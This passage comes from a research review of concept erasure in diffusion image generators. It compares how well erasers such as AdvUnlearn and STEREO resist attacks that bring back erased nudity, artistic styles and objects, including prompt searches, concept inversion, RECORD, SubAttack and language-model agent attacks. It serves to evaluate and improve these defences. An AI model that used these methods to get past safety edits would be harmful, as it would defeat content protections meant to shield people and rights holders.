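Lu and colleagues looked for the difference in ordinary outputs by tracking what models drew in place of a concept as the erasure grew stronger. They compared both variants of ESD with two methods that aim to make the concept less likely. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to do this. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy to make the concept more likely, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. With ESD, the pictures shifted towards what the model draws without a prompt, stayed varied, and changed little as the edit got stronger. With the other two methods, the pictures kept moving away from the original concept and often settled on one consistent replacement. This fits the theory, but Lu and colleagues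 note that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

Removal also seems to do more damage. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of pictures from UCE and 71.3% from ESD-x, but in only 52.2% after gradient ascent. STEREO, at 52.8%, is close to gradient ascent, which suggests it does more than redirect the prompt. Its results were less consistent when Lu and colleagues gave it visual context, and they say their division "is not absolute". The input-filter hypothesis fits STEREO least well of the robust erasers they tested.

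If text is the weak point, an eraser that trains on pictures should do better. *VisualErase* (2026) presents one that edits the concept out of copies of pictures, then trains the model so that generation paths leading to the concept end at the edited copies. Across seven attacks, the highest success rate was 0% for style, 8% for celebrities and 0.1% for nudity. How far this supports the critics depends on how much those attacks differed from the method's own training.

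### Words and knowledge

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Forgetting*, make a stronger claim. They describe generation as a mapping from words, such as "Van Gogh", to knowledge stored in the weights, such as textures, contours and layouts. Erasure could destroy the knowledge or break the mapping. They argue that if the knowledge were gone, no prompt could produce the complete concept. Most erased models still produce it some of the time, so Li and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is intact and that erasure has broken only part of the mapping.

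Li and colleagues also try to measure how much of the mapping erasure breaks. They ran more than 500 prompts naming the concept through the original and the erased model, with no attack, and recorded the noise each model predicted at every step. They averaged the mean and variance of those predictions across prompts and compared the two models using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Forget-Me-Not (FMN), an eraser that weakens the model's attention to the concept, the MMD was 0.07, and 74.0% of the images still showed the concept. For STEREO, the MMD was 5.26, and 12.5% of the images still showed it. They take a larger discrepancy to mean that fewer paths from words to knowledge remain.

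The link is looser than those two cases suggest, because MMD separates weak erasers from strong ones but does not rank the strong ones. Li and colleagues' appendix includes four nudity-erased models with an MMD above 3. In order of increasing MMD, these models produced nudity in 9.5%, 0.0%, 18.0% and 12.5% of images.

More importantly, the MMD cannot show whether an eraser broke the mapping or destroyed the knowledge. Either would change the model's predictions for prompts that name the concept and make the concept appear less often. General damage to the model would also raise the MMD. A better test would compare the two models' predictions with an empty prompt, first on noisy pictures of the concept and then on noisy pictures of unrelated things. A large gap in the first comparison and a small one in the second would point to lost knowledge.

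A non-zero rate also doesn't show that the knowledge is intact. If a model needs some knowledge of a concept to draw it, then a model that sometimes draws it has kept some. But it may have lost a good deal, such as most of the variety in its pictures or all but the most common versions of an object. For nudity, a non-zero rate may not show even that some knowledge remains, because Li and colleagues' detector counts men's bare chests. The argument also doesn't apply to models that never produce the concept, such as the one at 0.0%. Li and colleagues allow that SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights most relevant to the concept, may be an exception. Their attack rarely recovered nudity from it, and they suggest that SalUn either eroded the knowledge slightly or broke the mapping completely.

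### Reachable, intact or useless

Critics often switch between three claims that need different evidence: that an attacker can make the model generate the concept, that the model's knowledge of it is intact, and that the defence is useless in practice.

One successful attack is nearly enough to show that an erased concept is still reachable, but the attacker must also rule out having supplied the concept through the input. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, argue that even AdvUnlearn and STEREO mainly cut the link between text and image. But they also found that an unconstrained search for starting noise could make a randomly initialised model reconstruct a picture of the concept, so a recognisable picture does not prove that an erased model retains the concept.

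To show that knowledge is intact, researchers have to compare the erased model with the original, ideally by reading the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough to read. They trained the networks to recognise simple logical patterns, then tuned three erasure methods until the networks never detected one chosen pattern. They measured how much the direction of the weights encoding that pattern had changed, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means an unrelated one. The change was at most 0.002 for gradient ascent and 0.017 for task vectors, but about 1 for distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the target.

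A network can consistently fail to show a concept while still encoding it almost intact, and whether that happens depends on the method. The result also fits poorly with the work of Lu and colleagues, who treat gradient ascent as a leading example of removal. The toy networks only classify patterns, so they may be a poor guide to image generators, but a method's name is weak evidence of how it changes the weights.

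In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied full-sized image generators using sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that respond to the concept more strongly in the original model than in the erased one. They then added the original model's values for those features to the erased model's activity as it generated images. Taking the better of two versions of this method, they recovered the concept in 26 of 28 combinations of erasure method and concept for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

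Knowledge of the styles may survive despite their low figure, because a simpler probe, which added the average difference in activity, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner where the sparse probe mostly failed. The high figure for objects may overstate what survives, since the added values come from the original model and may carry the concept with them. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, with the probe fixed in advance, only 7 of 48 pictures passed the detector, compared with none for random features. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information survives, and none of their six erasers used adversarial training.

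Whether a defence is useless depends on who attacks it and what its developer promised. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights, knows which eraser the developer used, and has example pictures and a fair amount of computing power. They acknowledge the attack's "limited practicality" and found that all seven erasers worked when the prompt named the concept directly. Erasure can therefore be useful on a service that accepts only typed prompts. But ESD's developers promised protection even against someone who has the weights, and one successful attack by such a person refutes that promise.

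## Whether robust erasers withstand prompt attacks they did not train on

Robust erasers do best against prompt attacks, but whether such an attack is unseen depends on the eraser. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are similar to the inner attack that AdvUnlearn trains against, while STEREO and RECE do not train against any token search.

### Nudity under four attacks

Xiang and colleagues tested nudity-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four prompt attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent. ESD, SalUn and MACE (a method for erasing many concepts at once) are trained without an inner attack.

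| Attack | ESD | MACE | SalUn | RECE | STEREO | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 13.10 | 6.00 | 1.70 | 22.80 | 5.50 | 1.70 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.53 | 6.32 | 0.00 | 10.53 | 8.42 | 2.11 |
| P4D | 69.01 | 75.35 | 15.49 | 66.20 | 24.65 | 18.31 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05 | 81.69 | 13.38 | 63.38 | 25.35 | 23.24 |

The STEREO results are the strongest support here for the claim that robust erasers withstand unfamiliar attacks. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded about a third as often on STEREO as on ESD, although STEREO never trained against a search for tokens. AdvUnlearn did slightly better, and its figures are consistent across research groups. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, reported rates under P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk that differ from those in the table by only two and three prompts out of 142, respectively.

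That agreement is useful because researchers who publish these figures have little reason to run the older attacks at full strength. Low success rates for those attacks make a new eraser look robust, and they make a new attack, like the one Xiang and colleagues proposed, look like an advance.

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only somewhat less often on RECE than on UCE, the method it builds on, as RECE's developers also found in their own tests. The MMA-Diffusion prompts worked more often on RECE than on ESD.

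The MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell rows are weaker evidence than they look, because Xiang and colleagues ran no new search for them. They reused 1,000 prompts released by MMA-Diffusion's developers and 95 from Ring-A-Bell's. MACE resisted both lists about as well as STEREO did, but P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which run a new search for each model, broke MACE more than 75% of the time. Both lists also come from searches on ordinary text encoders. AdvUnlearn replaces the text encoder, so these prompts may no longer mean what they did. An attacker with a copy of the new encoder could repeat the search on it.

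SalUn, which trains without an inner attack, matched or beat AdvUnlearn under every attack in the table, so adversarial training is not the only way to resist prompt attacks. AdvUnlearn did less damage to image quality, however. Zhang and colleagues measured an FID of 19.34 for AdvUnlearn and 33.62 for SalUn (higher is worse).

An attack success rate of 23% is a large improvement on 76%, but it would not stop a determined person who has the weights. If each attempt independently had a 23% chance of success, at least one of ten different prompts would succeed about 93% of the time.

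### Styles and objects

When the erased concept was Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues found that P4D never succeeded against AdvUnlearn or STEREO, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 2% of prompts against AdvUnlearn and none against STEREO. Against ESD, the two attacks succeeded on 30% and 32% of prompts. RECE was again the exception and did worse than ESD, at 62% and 64%. When the erased concept was the tench, a kind of fish, P4D succeeded on 0% of prompts against STEREO and UnlearnDiffAtk on 2%, compared with 32% and 46% against ESD.

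These tests used 50 prompts each, so 2% is a single prompt, and a true success rate of about 6% could still produce no successes in 50 tries. But the developers' own tests also found low success rates. Zhang and colleagues reported that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn on 4% of prompts for tench and 8% for garbage trucks. PEZ and PH2P, two weaker prompt searches, succeeded on at most 6% of prompts for any style or object tested.

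Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, compared more robust erasers under UnlearnDiffAtk. STEREO scored 0% for both Van Gogh and garbage trucks. AdvUnlearn scored 3.98% for Van Gogh and 2.03% for garbage trucks, and RACE scored 2.76% for Van Gogh, 15.90% for garbage trucks and 32.17% for nudity. In a wider comparison that also included paraphrased prompts and prompts for neighbouring concepts, they found Receler broadly vulnerable, a less encouraging result than its developers reported for paraphrases.

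### What the inner attack contributes

Low rates alone do not show that the inner attack caused them, because robust erasers also differ from ESD in other ways. A better test removes only the inner attack from a method, as Saha and colleagues did with their own eraser, PARSE.

PARSE edits the values that cross-attention layers compute from the prompt. It searches the text encoder's vocabulary for tokens that steer the denoiser much as the target concept does, then removes the directions those tokens share while protecting the directions that other tokens depend on. It then runs an inner attack, which learns a word embedding that brings the concept back. If removing that embedding's direction would not harm other concepts, PARSE adds it to the set to be removed. It repeats this process up to five times.

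Adding the inner attack to training cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity prompts from 27% to 5.41%, and Ring-A-Bell's from 20% to 2.70%. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate also fell from 4.5% to 0% for Van Gogh and from 6% to 0% for garbage trucks.

This is stronger evidence that protection carries over than the paraphrase test on Receler gave, because these prompts were optimised to succeed. The inner attack used in training learned continuous vectors from pictures, and the protection extended to attacks that search for real tokens. This makes sense, since a search over all vectors covers a larger space than a search over only those that correspond to words. It gives no reason to expect that training against token searches would protect against continuous vectors.

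### Prompts that still get through

Li and colleagues, who argue that erased concepts survive as intact knowledge, also ran five prompt attacks on nudity-erased models. Three did badly against robust erasers: MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D all succeeded on 0% of prompts for AdvUnlearn and between 2% and 4% for STEREO. But SneakyPrompt, a search that only queries the generator, succeeded on 56% of prompts for AdvUnlearn, though on none for STEREO or RECE. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 58% for STEREO and 16% for AdvUnlearn.

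Each eraser was weak against an attack that the other resisted fairly well, so a developer who had tested with only one of these attacks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model. Surprisingly, SneakyPrompt, which sees only outputs, did far better on AdvUnlearn than attacks with full access, which may mean that the gradients those attacks used were misleading. But this is a single result, and SneakyPrompt's success depends on how many queries it is allowed, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

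Saha and colleagues write that nudity can return in STEREO under Ring-A-Bell, based on example pictures. The examples show that STEREO sometimes fails under this attack, but not that it is particularly weak against it. The measured rate was 3.11%, practically the same as AdvUnlearn's 3.10%. Concept Ablation's results in the same comparison better illustrate the risk of relying on one attack. Concept Ablation has no inner attack, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 26.98% of the time, but Ring-A-Bell succeeded 88.57% of the time, almost as often as it did against the original model.

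RECORD, an attack with a better search method, poses a more serious problem for AdvUnlearn. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack, which needs the weights of both the erased and the original model. RECORD optimizes the same objective as P4D, starting from random tokens and changing one position at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, computes the loss for each, and keeps a replacement only if it lowers the loss on a fixed reference set. The result is ordinary text. The table gives success rates in per cent.

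| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn, no attack | AdvUnlearn, P4D | AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, RECORD | ESD, RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 33.0 | 64.0 |
| Church | 1.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| Garbage truck | 0.2 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| Parachute | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 35.6 | 44.6 |
| Nudity | 38.4 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 39.2 | 70.6 |

The nudity row is not evidence against AdvUnlearn's resistance to attack, because RECORD did no better than prompts that simply asked for nudity. The high rate before the attack may be partly due to the detector. Beerens and colleagues used another diffusion model to pick the best-fitting label from a short list, instead of using NudeNet.

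The other rows are harder to discount. Under RECORD, the near-zero attack success rates against AdvUnlearn for styles and objects rose to between 33% and 57%, and AdvUnlearn's advantage over ESD shrank or, for garbage trucks, disappeared. The comparison with UnlearnDiffAtk does overstate RECORD's advantage, because Beerens and colleagues gave every attack the same long prompt to fill, which seems to suit UnlearnDiffAtk poorly. UnlearnDiffAtk reached only 5.4% against ESD for Van Gogh, where Xiang and colleagues got 32%. But RECORD's own success rates don't depend on how well the other attacks did.

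RECORD has the same goal as the attack AdvUnlearn trained on, so an unfamiliar loss cannot explain its success. But RECORD rewrites the whole prompt, whereas AdvUnlearn's inner attack learned only a prefix. Beerens and colleagues found that RECORD's successful prompts lay far from the concept's name in the embedding space. This weakens the hope that all text attacks end up in one region that training can make harmless, but does not rule it out, because distance between embeddings is only a rough guide to how the denoiser will treat them. Beerens and colleagues did not run RECORD on STEREO or RECE. STEREO would be the more interesting test because its inner search is wider.

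Garbage trucks may be a real weak point for AdvUnlearn. Li and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on every prompt for this concept, compared with 8% in the developers' tests and 2.03% in those of Saha and colleagues. The high P4D and RECORD rates in the table also give some evidence of a weakness. But Li and colleagues' own starting-noise attack, which beat UnlearnDiffAtk in most of their tests, reached only 32% on AdvUnlearn here. Loading the original text encoder by mistake during the UnlearnDiffAtk run would explain both numbers, since all of AdvUnlearn's protection is in its modified text encoder, but this is a guess. Li and colleagues also found AdvUnlearn more vulnerable to UnlearnDiffAtk than ESD was for Van Gogh (22% against 6%) and parachutes (20% against 12%). On samples of this size, the parachute gap could easily be chance.

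Attackers may soon rely less on fixed algorithms. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces STACE, a team of language-model agents that reads earlier research, proposes a way to recover an erased concept, writes the code, and revises the idea based on the resulting images. Across ten concepts erased with ESD, STACE recovered the concept in 51.1% of images, compared with 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell. It did best relative to other methods on concepts they barely recovered, such as Superman, where STACE reached 17% and Ring-A-Bell 2%.

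None of the six erasers in that study trains against an inner attack, so the results bear on robust erasers only indirectly. SalUn's results hint at how robust erasers might fare. It resisted the standard prompt attacks on nudity very well, but averaged over several concepts, half of the strategies that the agents devised against it produced at least one picture of the erased concept in ten tries. That is a lenient criterion for success, and the other concepts may have been easier to recover than nudity.

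### Why papers disagree about the same eraser and attack

Published success rates for the same attack on the same eraser can differ more than tenfold. In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) followed the test setup of STEREO's developers and found that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO on 4.21% of nudity prompts. Xiang and colleagues found 25.35%, and Li and colleagues found 58%. The table lists these rates alongside the attack's success rates on three other erasers, all in per cent.

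| Tested by | ESD | RECE | STEREO | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miksa and colleagues | 43.15 | 53.08 | 4.21 | 3.40 |
| Saha and colleagues | 44.21 | 54.01 | 5.41 | 5.42 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 76.05 | 63.38 | 25.35 | 23.24 |
| Li and colleagues | 82.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |

Sampling error could explain why Li and colleagues report 16% for AdvUnlearn and Xiang and colleagues report 23.24%. Li and colleagues' rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests they used only 50 prompts. The gap between the STEREO results is too large to be sampling error. Allowing for that error, Li and colleagues' 58% on 50 prompts implies a true rate above 40%, while Xiang and colleagues' 25.35% on 142 prompts implies one below about 33%.

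The papers document their prompts better than the rest of their test setups, and the prompts differ in how reliably they make the original model produce nudity. In the tests by Miksa and colleagues, the original model did so on only 74.73% of prompts without an attack, so about a quarter were too mild to produce nudity even from that model. Xiang and colleagues used the 142 prompts from the UnlearnDiffAtk experiments, for which Zhang and colleagues list a rate of 100% for the original model. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which the original model produced nudity ten times out of ten. The rates for ESD, RECE and STEREO each rise from Miksa's tests to Xiang's to Li's.

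When Miksa and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on the original model, it succeeded on 90.27% of their prompts. Rescaling the 4.21% success rate against STEREO to that maximum gives only 4.7%, so the lower maximum explains little of the gap. If the mild prompts explain the rest, a robust eraser must handle prompts that only hint at nudity much better than prompts that explicitly ask for it. That is plausible, and it would mean that the lowest published rates describe the easiest cases.

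The detectors also differ, though the papers describe them less fully. Li and colleagues list six labels that count as nudity, including men's bare chests and exposed buttocks. Xiang and colleagues name NudeNet and follow the UnlearnDiffAtk protocol. A broad list of labels should raise the rates for every eraser, yet Li and colleagues report a lower rate for AdvUnlearn than Xiang and colleagues do. The labels could still account for part of STEREO's 58% if STEREO tends to replace nudity with shirtless men and AdvUnlearn does not. Recounting the same images without the label for men's bare chests would show whether this is the case.

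Some of the disagreement appears even without an attack. Unattacked, STEREO produced nudity on 1.05% of prompts for Miksa and colleagues and 12.5% for Li and colleagues. The gap could come from different prompts, detectors, or checkpoints (saved copies of the erased model). The same eraser can produce different models depending on how it is trained. AdvUnlearn is sensitive to a single weight in its loss, and when Xue and colleagues trained ESD for 500 epochs instead of 200, the share of the agents' strategies that worked fell from 68% to 39%. Xiang and colleagues sensibly chose erasers with public code and reproducible results, but that does not establish that they attacked the same copy of STEREO as Li and colleagues.

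The effort put into each attack also varies. Xiang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk the way its developers did and gave P4D the same number of search steps. Li and colleagues describe what access each attack needs but not how long they let the older attacks search. Their P4D success rates look too low, because P4D succeeded on 14% of prompts against ESD while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 82%, and the two attacks scored almost alike in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The 0% success rate they report for P4D against AdvUnlearn is therefore poor evidence that AdvUnlearn is robust.

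For nudity, AdvUnlearn and STEREO have lower rates than ESD in every row of the table, whatever the prompts or detector. It is unclear which of the two is better, because their rates are within about two points of each other in three of the studies and 42 points apart in the fourth. A study could find the cause of the 42-point gap by running UnlearnDiffAtk on one public copy of each eraser, with both the 142 prompts and Li and colleagues' stricter selection, and scoring every picture under both sets of labels.

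## Whether protection extends to learned word embeddings

A prompt attack must produce a prompt made of real tokens, whereas concept inversion learns a new embedding vector that need not match any word. An erasure method that resists prompt attacks may therefore still fail against concept inversion.

### How concept inversion works

Before a text encoder processes a prompt, the software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table. Concept inversion adds one row to that table. The attacker collects a few pictures of the target concept, for instance from an image search, and writes a neutral prompt with a placeholder where the concept's name would go. The attacker then adds noise to the pictures, has the erased model predict the noise, and adjusts the placeholder's vector $v$ until the predictions are as accurate as possible:

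$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v), t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the text encoder's output for the prompt containing $v$, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. People had already used this technique, called textual inversion, to add a new object or style to Stable Diffusion from a few photographs. Pham and colleagues applied it to erased models, and later papers call the attack CCE or CI.

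*SuMa* points out that UnlearnDiffAtk minimises the same loss as concept inversion. But UnlearnDiffAtk must build its prompt from the finite set of existing token embeddings, while concept inversion can learn any vector in the embedding space.

In the *SuMa* experiments, the attack's success rate for each concept comes from 200 pictures made with a single learned vector, so one failed search for that vector could make a model look almost perfectly robust.

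In the original 2023 experiments, Pham and colleagues tested seven erasers, none of which had an inner attack. With ESD, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.2% of pictures before the attack and 60.1% after it, averaged over ten kinds of object, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For two erased celebrities, the recognition rate with ESD rose from 0.4% to 60.7%. For nudity, the average number of exposed body parts detected across the seven erasers rose from 26 to 171, exceeding the original model's 100. This is probably because many of the test prompts refer to nudity only indirectly, while the learned vector represents it directly.

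Pham and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". Against Forget-Me-Not, the attack recovered no churches or English springer spaniels. Two other methods steer the sampling process instead of editing weights, and ordinary textual inversion failed against them until Pham and colleagues rewrote the loss to account for the steering. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attack needs to be adapted to the defence.

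### AdvUnlearn and STEREO under the same attack

AdvUnlearn trains against a vector placed in front of the concept's name, whereas STEREO trains against embeddings that concept inversion finds. Three research groups have run both concept inversion and a prompt attack on the two erasers. The table gives the attacks' success rates for nudity, in per cent.

| Tested by | Eraser | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
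|---|---|---|---|
| Miksa and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 3.40 | 66.31 |
| | STEREO | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| | RECE | 53.08 | 46.31 |
| Xiang and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 23.24 | 76.76 |
| | STEREO | 25.35 | 16.90 |
| | RECE | 63.38 | 66.90 |
| Yin and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 21.13 | 57.75 |
| | STEREO | 30.99 | 5.63 |
| | RACE | 47.00 | 71.13 |
| | S-GRACE | 12.68 | 59.86 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO look about equally robust to UnlearnDiffAtk in the first two studies, and AdvUnlearn looks better in the third. When the attack is concept inversion instead, the success rate against AdvUnlearn more than doubles in every study, while the rate against STEREO stays level or falls. Even the AdvUnlearn developers' figure for concept inversion, 39.44%, is more than twice the highest rate for STEREO.

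Adversarial training gave AdvUnlearn little or no advantage against concept inversion over ESD, which is not trained against attacks. Concept inversion succeeded against ESD 86.31% of the time in tests by Miksa and colleagues and 74.65% in tests by Xiang and colleagues, who found AdvUnlearn slightly more vulnerable. Among the erasers that Yin and colleagues tested, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded least often against S-GRACE, but concept inversion broke it more than half the time.

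For Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues report attack success rates of 44% against AdvUnlearn, 40% against RECE and 4% against STEREO. The rate against ESD was only 8%. AdvUnlearn did worst of the eight erasers they tested, possibly because it leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the learned vector only has to get past the modified text encoder.

The 44% may be too low, because concept inversion seems to have worked poorly on styles in those tests. It succeeded only 14% of the time against Concept Ablation, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 77% of the time. *SuMa* reports much higher rates for Van Gogh, 79% against Concept Ablation and 83% against AdvUnlearn.

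*SuMa* also tests the erasure of narrower targets: celebrities, characters such as Mickey Mouse, and specific objects such as dog breeds. The table gives the range of average success rates across these three categories and Van Gogh for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Eraser | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation (no inner attack) | 67–92% | 78–97% | 18.0–19.3 |
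| RACE | 6–47% | 74–95% | 21.3–26.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3–52% | 76–95% | 17.5–18.5 |
| STEREO | 0–5% | 0–5% | 26.3–28.0 |

RACE and AdvUnlearn are again much more vulnerable to concept inversion than to the prompt attack. RACE changes the denoiser, so training only the text encoder, as AdvUnlearn does, can't fully explain the difference.

STEREO's protection appears to reduce image quality considerably in this table, with FID rising by about 11 from the original model's 17.04. But the *SuMa* experiments used a reimplementation of STEREO, which may have erased more aggressively than the developers' version. Yin and colleagues list an FID of 16.19 for STEREO with Van Gogh erased, compared with 14.05 for the original model, a rise of only about 2. The low rates for nudity come from three other groups, so they don't depend on the reimplementation.

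Computing time is not a good reason to leave concept inversion out of the inner attack. STEREO, which defends against it, takes 40 minutes, the same as ESD, while AdvUnlearn takes 1,170. These timings come from Yin and colleagues, although they also say that STEREO's defence requires significant computation.

### How much of the embedding space training has to cover

AdvUnlearn, RACE and S-GRACE all train against continuous vectors, which need not match any word in the vocabulary, but that alone isn't enough to protect against learned embeddings. The training vectors also have to differ enough from the concept's name. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) used textual inversion to learn vectors at set similarities to the name "Van Gogh". In the original Stable Diffusion, vectors at a wide range of similarities produced the style. ESD blocked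 those close to the name, but most of the others still produced the style.

Three robust erasers may fail against learned embeddings because their training attacks stay close to the concept's name or meaning. RACE limits how far its inner attack can move from the concept's embedding, AdvUnlearn keeps the name in the prompt, and S-GRACE penalises vectors that stray from the concept's meaning. This penalty greatly improved S-GRACE's resistance to prompt attacks, but it may also have kept the search away from the vectors that concept inversion finds.

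*SuMa* compared learned embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Erasing one learned embedding with Concept Ablation also disabled others whose similarity to it was between 0.6 and 1. But running concept inversion again on the erased model found new embeddings that restored the concept, at similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4.

Repeating this cycle gives a list of embeddings $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ for one concept. To measure how well the first few cover a later one, $x$, *SuMa* uses the cosine between $x$ and its projection $P_t x$ onto the space spanned by the first $t$ embeddings:

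$$\cos(x, P_t x) = \frac{\lVert P_t x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

With three embeddings, this averaged more than 0.6. STEREO's second stage then erased either the first two or the first three embeddings from the original model. Concept inversion succeeded 85.32% of the time when two were erased and 3.21% when three were. With three erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 1.52% of the time.

This comparison is better evidence that coverage matters than the one between AdvUnlearn and STEREO, because these two models differ only in how many embeddings were erased, whereas those two erasers differ in many ways. It also shows that stopping one round early could be a serious mistake. The explanation is less certain than the result, because a cosine of 0.6 means that only 36% of the new embedding's squared length lies in the erased space ($0.6^2 = 0.36$). That is far more than for a random vector, but most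 of the squared length still lies outside.

An eraser can target the right embeddings and still fail if its edit is too weak. *SuMa* proposes an eraser that collects embeddings as STEREO does, then trains the cross-attention layers so that their keys and values for those embeddings match those of a more general concept, such as a cat in place of Grumpy Cat. A second loss trains the denoiser's noise prediction. Across ten concepts, concept inversion succeeded 3% to 19% of the time with both losses, but 29% to 76% of the time without the second. RECE doesn't train the noise prediction either, which may partly explain why it does badly in the earlier table.

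### Whether STEREO only passes a familiar test

STEREO's training already covers concept inversion, because its inner attack uses the same loss, the same form and the same kind of example pictures. A sceptic could say that STEREO's 4.21% comes from an attack it was trained on, and so gives no more assurance about other attacks than AdvUnlearn's 3.40% under UnlearnDiffAtk did.

STEREO did more than block the particular embeddings it was trained against, because the testers learned new ones on the finished model. The *SuMa* eraser passed a similar check with example pictures that its training had not used. STEREO's training also gave it some protection against token searches, whereas training against perturbed prompts gave AdvUnlearn almost none against concept inversion. Testing whether STEREO's protection covers learned embeddings in general would require attacks that search for them differently.

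*Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that searches for embeddings without using the erased model. The attacker learns an embedding for the concept in the original Stable Diffusion, retrains that model to produce a neutral picture for the embedding, and repeats. The later embeddings lie further from the concept's name, so erasure methods are less likely to have covered them.

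In tests on ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation, embeddings from the new attack restored nudity in 64.9% of pictures on average, Van Gogh's style in 45.3% and Barack Obama's face in 55.5%. Embeddings from ordinary concept inversion transfer less well between models. One for Obama, learned on the Forget-Me-Not model, worked 56% of the time there, 5% on ESD and never on UCE. The new attack's rates were 81%, 32% and 39%. The attacker still needs a way to feed the embedding into the erased model, but no longer needs that model's weights to find it.

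None of those four erasers uses an inner attack during training. Han and colleagues' search also closely resembles STEREO's first stage, since both alternate between finding an embedding and erasing it. STEREO would probably resist the embeddings this search finds, but that would be little evidence that it resists unfamiliar attacks. AdvUnlearn's resistance is harder to predict because the embeddings would pass through a modified text encoder that the search never used.

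SubAttack, introduced in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025), would be a harder test. It builds an attack embedding $u$ as a weighted sum of the vocabulary's own vectors, with no negative weights. It then removes the direction of $u$ from every vector $v_i$ in the vocabulary:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \frac{v_i^\top u}{u^\top u}\,u$$

The next attack embedding is a sum of these trimmed vectors, so it must be at right angles to $u$. Repeating the process gives a set of embeddings that all target the same concept but share no direction. The attack restored nudity, styles and objects in ESD, Forget-Me-Not, UCE and SPM, which erases concepts through a small added adapter. These four have no inner attack either, so the results show that one concept can have several unrelated embeddings, but they don't show whether any of those embeddings still work after STEREO.

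SubAttack could test the *SuMa* explanation directly. An attacker would first remove the directions of all the embeddings on STEREO's list, then search the remaining space for a new embedding. Its cosine with the erased space would be 0, far below the 0.6 that *SuMa* associates with protection. If such an embedding restored the concept, STEREO's low rates would reflect where ordinary concept inversion happens to search. If repeated searches failed, there would be a much stronger case that STEREO protects against learned embeddings in general.

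### Protection without an inner attack

BARRIER, the eraser that Miksa and colleagues propose, is trained without an inner attack, yet concept inversion for nudity succeeded against it only 13.68% of the time. In the same tests, the attack succeeded 4.21% of the time against STEREO and 66.31% of the time against AdvUnlearn.

BARRIER starts with 800 pictures of nude people and 800 of clothed people, all generated by the original model. It records the activations that the nude pictures produce in certain layers and finds the few directions in which those activations vary most. Along each direction, it marks the range containing the middle 90% of the activations. It then trains the model to treat the nude pictures as it would clothed ones, with a penalty that discourages changes to how the layers respond just outside that range.

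The penalty covers whole regions instead of sample points. Suppose training changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, with positive part $\Delta W^+$ and negative part $\Delta W^-$, so that $\Delta W = \Delta W^+ - \Delta W^-$. For any activation between $a$ and $b$, the change in the layer's response lies between

$$\Delta W^+ a - \Delta W^- b \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta W^+ b - \Delta W^- a$$

and the penalty pushes both ends towards zero. This limits damage to the rest of the model but, as Miksa and colleagues acknowledge, guarantees nothing about how completely the concept is gone.

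BARRIER's robustness has been credited to its constraints on activations, but its erasing loss may also contribute. That loss comes from SalUn, which held concept inversion to 2.82% for nudity in Xiang and colleagues' tests, the lowest rate of the eight erasers. *SuMa* reports 7% for DUO, which trains on pictures showing nudity paired with versions edited to remove it. All three methods learn from pictures of the concept, so their training doesn't depend on finding every text input that leads to it.

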